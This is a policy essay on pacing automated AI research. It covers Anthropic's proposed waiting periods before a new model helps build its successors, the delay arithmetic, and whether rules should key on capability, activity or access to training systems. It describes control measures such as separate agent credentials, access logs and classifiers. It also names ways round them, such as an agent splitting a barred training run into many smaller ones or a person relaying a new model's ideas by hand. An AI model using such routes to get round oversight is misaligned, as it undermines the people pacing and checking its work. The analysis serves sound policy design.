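In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. It suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, because an international agreement could take too long.

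Forethought's earlier paper *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that each developer work out how fast it could advance safely and promise not to go faster, unless keeping that promise would leave it behind a clearly less cautious competitor. Anthropic's current policy has much the same exception.

In November, Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

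Such a wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research m times as fast, a wait of w days costs

delay = w · (1 − 1/m)

as long as the next model isn't finished before the wait ends. Suppose the next model would take 90 days with the old model's help and 60 with the new one's, so m is 1.5.

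| Waiting period | Time to the next model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | – |
| 14 days | 65 days | 5 days |
| 60 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |

With a 90-day wait, staff could not use the new model to build its immediate successor. A 14-day wait would mostly give them time to test the new model before relying on it. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since some stages of training take the same time whichever model the researchers use.

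Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. He supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days but, on the figures above, would delay the sixth model by only about 28 days. His criticism of the number is fair, but it doesn't establish that companies should stop altogether, which depends on how likely a disaster is.

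Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mathur reports his estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. With the invented figures, a 90-day wait would use up six months of that lead after six generations if Chinese developers didn't slow down. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so one that waited alone could lose its position much sooner. That is a strong argument for binding every American company to the wait at once, but a weaker one against having any wait. Companies would need limited exemptions from competition law to agree on a pace.

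Anthropic has already postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Those fixes justify the delay better than its length does, because extra time reduces risk only if people use it well.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call in September, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no need to slow down, according to The Indian Express. Naam doesn't make that political argument, but if he is right that real research lags far behind the forecasts, a speed limit is less urgent. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes evidence pointing the other way, such as an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers by 23%. One project with two people can't show how soon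 research will be automated. A waiting period that lengthened only as measured acceleration grew would cause little delay if the sceptics were right.

### Can a rule separate coding from model improvement?

Anthropic's 14-day promise applies to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Whether the promise applies therefore depends on the purpose of the work, which can be hard to determine when one agent does everything in the same code base. The table describes a hypothetical day's work at an AI company.

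| What the agent does | Why | Could it affect a later model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the page where customers pay | To collect payments | Hardly |
| Speeds up a program that reads files | To serve customers faster | Yes, if training uses the same program |
| Writes tests for a coding product | To find bugs | Yes, if somebody later uses them as training rewards |
| Adds a rule to its own scaffold | To finish tasks more reliably | Only indirectly, but the agent improves at once |
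| Starts a large training run | To build the next model | Yes |

The billing page and the training run are easy to classify, but the faster file reader is harder. A rule based on purpose would not cover it, because the agent wrote it for customers. A rule based on effects would cover it, but would also cover a lot of ordinary software, since training depends on databases, networks and operating systems. The tests are even harder to classify, because they don't affect any model until somebody makes a separate decision, perhaps months later.

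Automatic classification helps with statistics. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OpenAI sorts its agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating results. Some errors in such a count don't matter much if they stay the same from month to month, but they matter more when each label determines whether work may go ahead.

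Suppose a company makes 5,000 changes a week, 100 of which would materially affect training, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Each week it would catch 95 of the 100, miss five, and wrongly flag 245 of the other 4,900. Only 28% of its 340 warnings would be correct. Reviewers could work through 340 warnings, but they might stop reading them closely after a few weeks of mostly false alarms.

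A company can require approval at the points where code starts to affect a model, such as when somebody starts a training run, adds tests to the reward system, or replaces the model that agents use. These points are easier to control than the code itself because there are far fewer of them, and because a rule can't cleanly divide code by why an agent wrote it.

### Capability, activity or access

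A rule can take effect when a model becomes capable enough, when an agent does a certain kind of work, or when it gets access to the systems that train models.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Research goes twice as fast | Adds safeguards as models become more powerful | Hard to measure, and the evidence arrives late |
| Activity | Agents carry out research with no person directing it | Shows how the company uses its models | Depends on how people label the work |
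| Access | An agent can start large training runs or change rewards | Computers can enforce it and record each attempt | Misses help that reaches training through a person |

Safeguards should be stricter for more capable models, since it would make little sense to treat a weak coding assistant like a model that can run a research programme. But a capability threshold isn't reliable enough to use alone. Even with months of data, METR and Anthropic couldn't be sure whether the July models had crossed it.

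Activity is better suited to reporting. Anthropic's policy already uses it in one place, by requiring the company's risk reports to include any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company could avoid such a rule by having an employee approve each step without much thought. To prevent this, the rule would need to describe what the employee has to understand, as the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues would.

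The most practical way to set permissions is by what an agent can access. A company could give agents separate credentials for writing code, starting training runs, changing rewards and reading model weights. An auditor could then check the access records without having to determine exactly how much the company's research had sped up. The limits would have to cover total use, because an agent barred from one large run could otherwise split it into 100 smaller ones.

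A waiting period would also be easier to check if it were written as a rule about access. For 60 days, the training systems would reject the new model's credentials, and an evaluator inside the company could confirm this from the logs. The new model could still repair the billing page. It could also speed up the file reader that training also uses, unless the company kept the old copy for training until the wait ended.

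Even then, a researcher could ask the new model how to improve a training method and type the answer in by hand. The training system would detect only an employee with a valid password. Companies could log conversations with new models and search them for this kind of help, but they would again have to classify the work, and they would be closely monitoring their researchers. An access rule is therefore far more reliable at slowing agents that work directly on training than at stopping people from using a new model's ideas.
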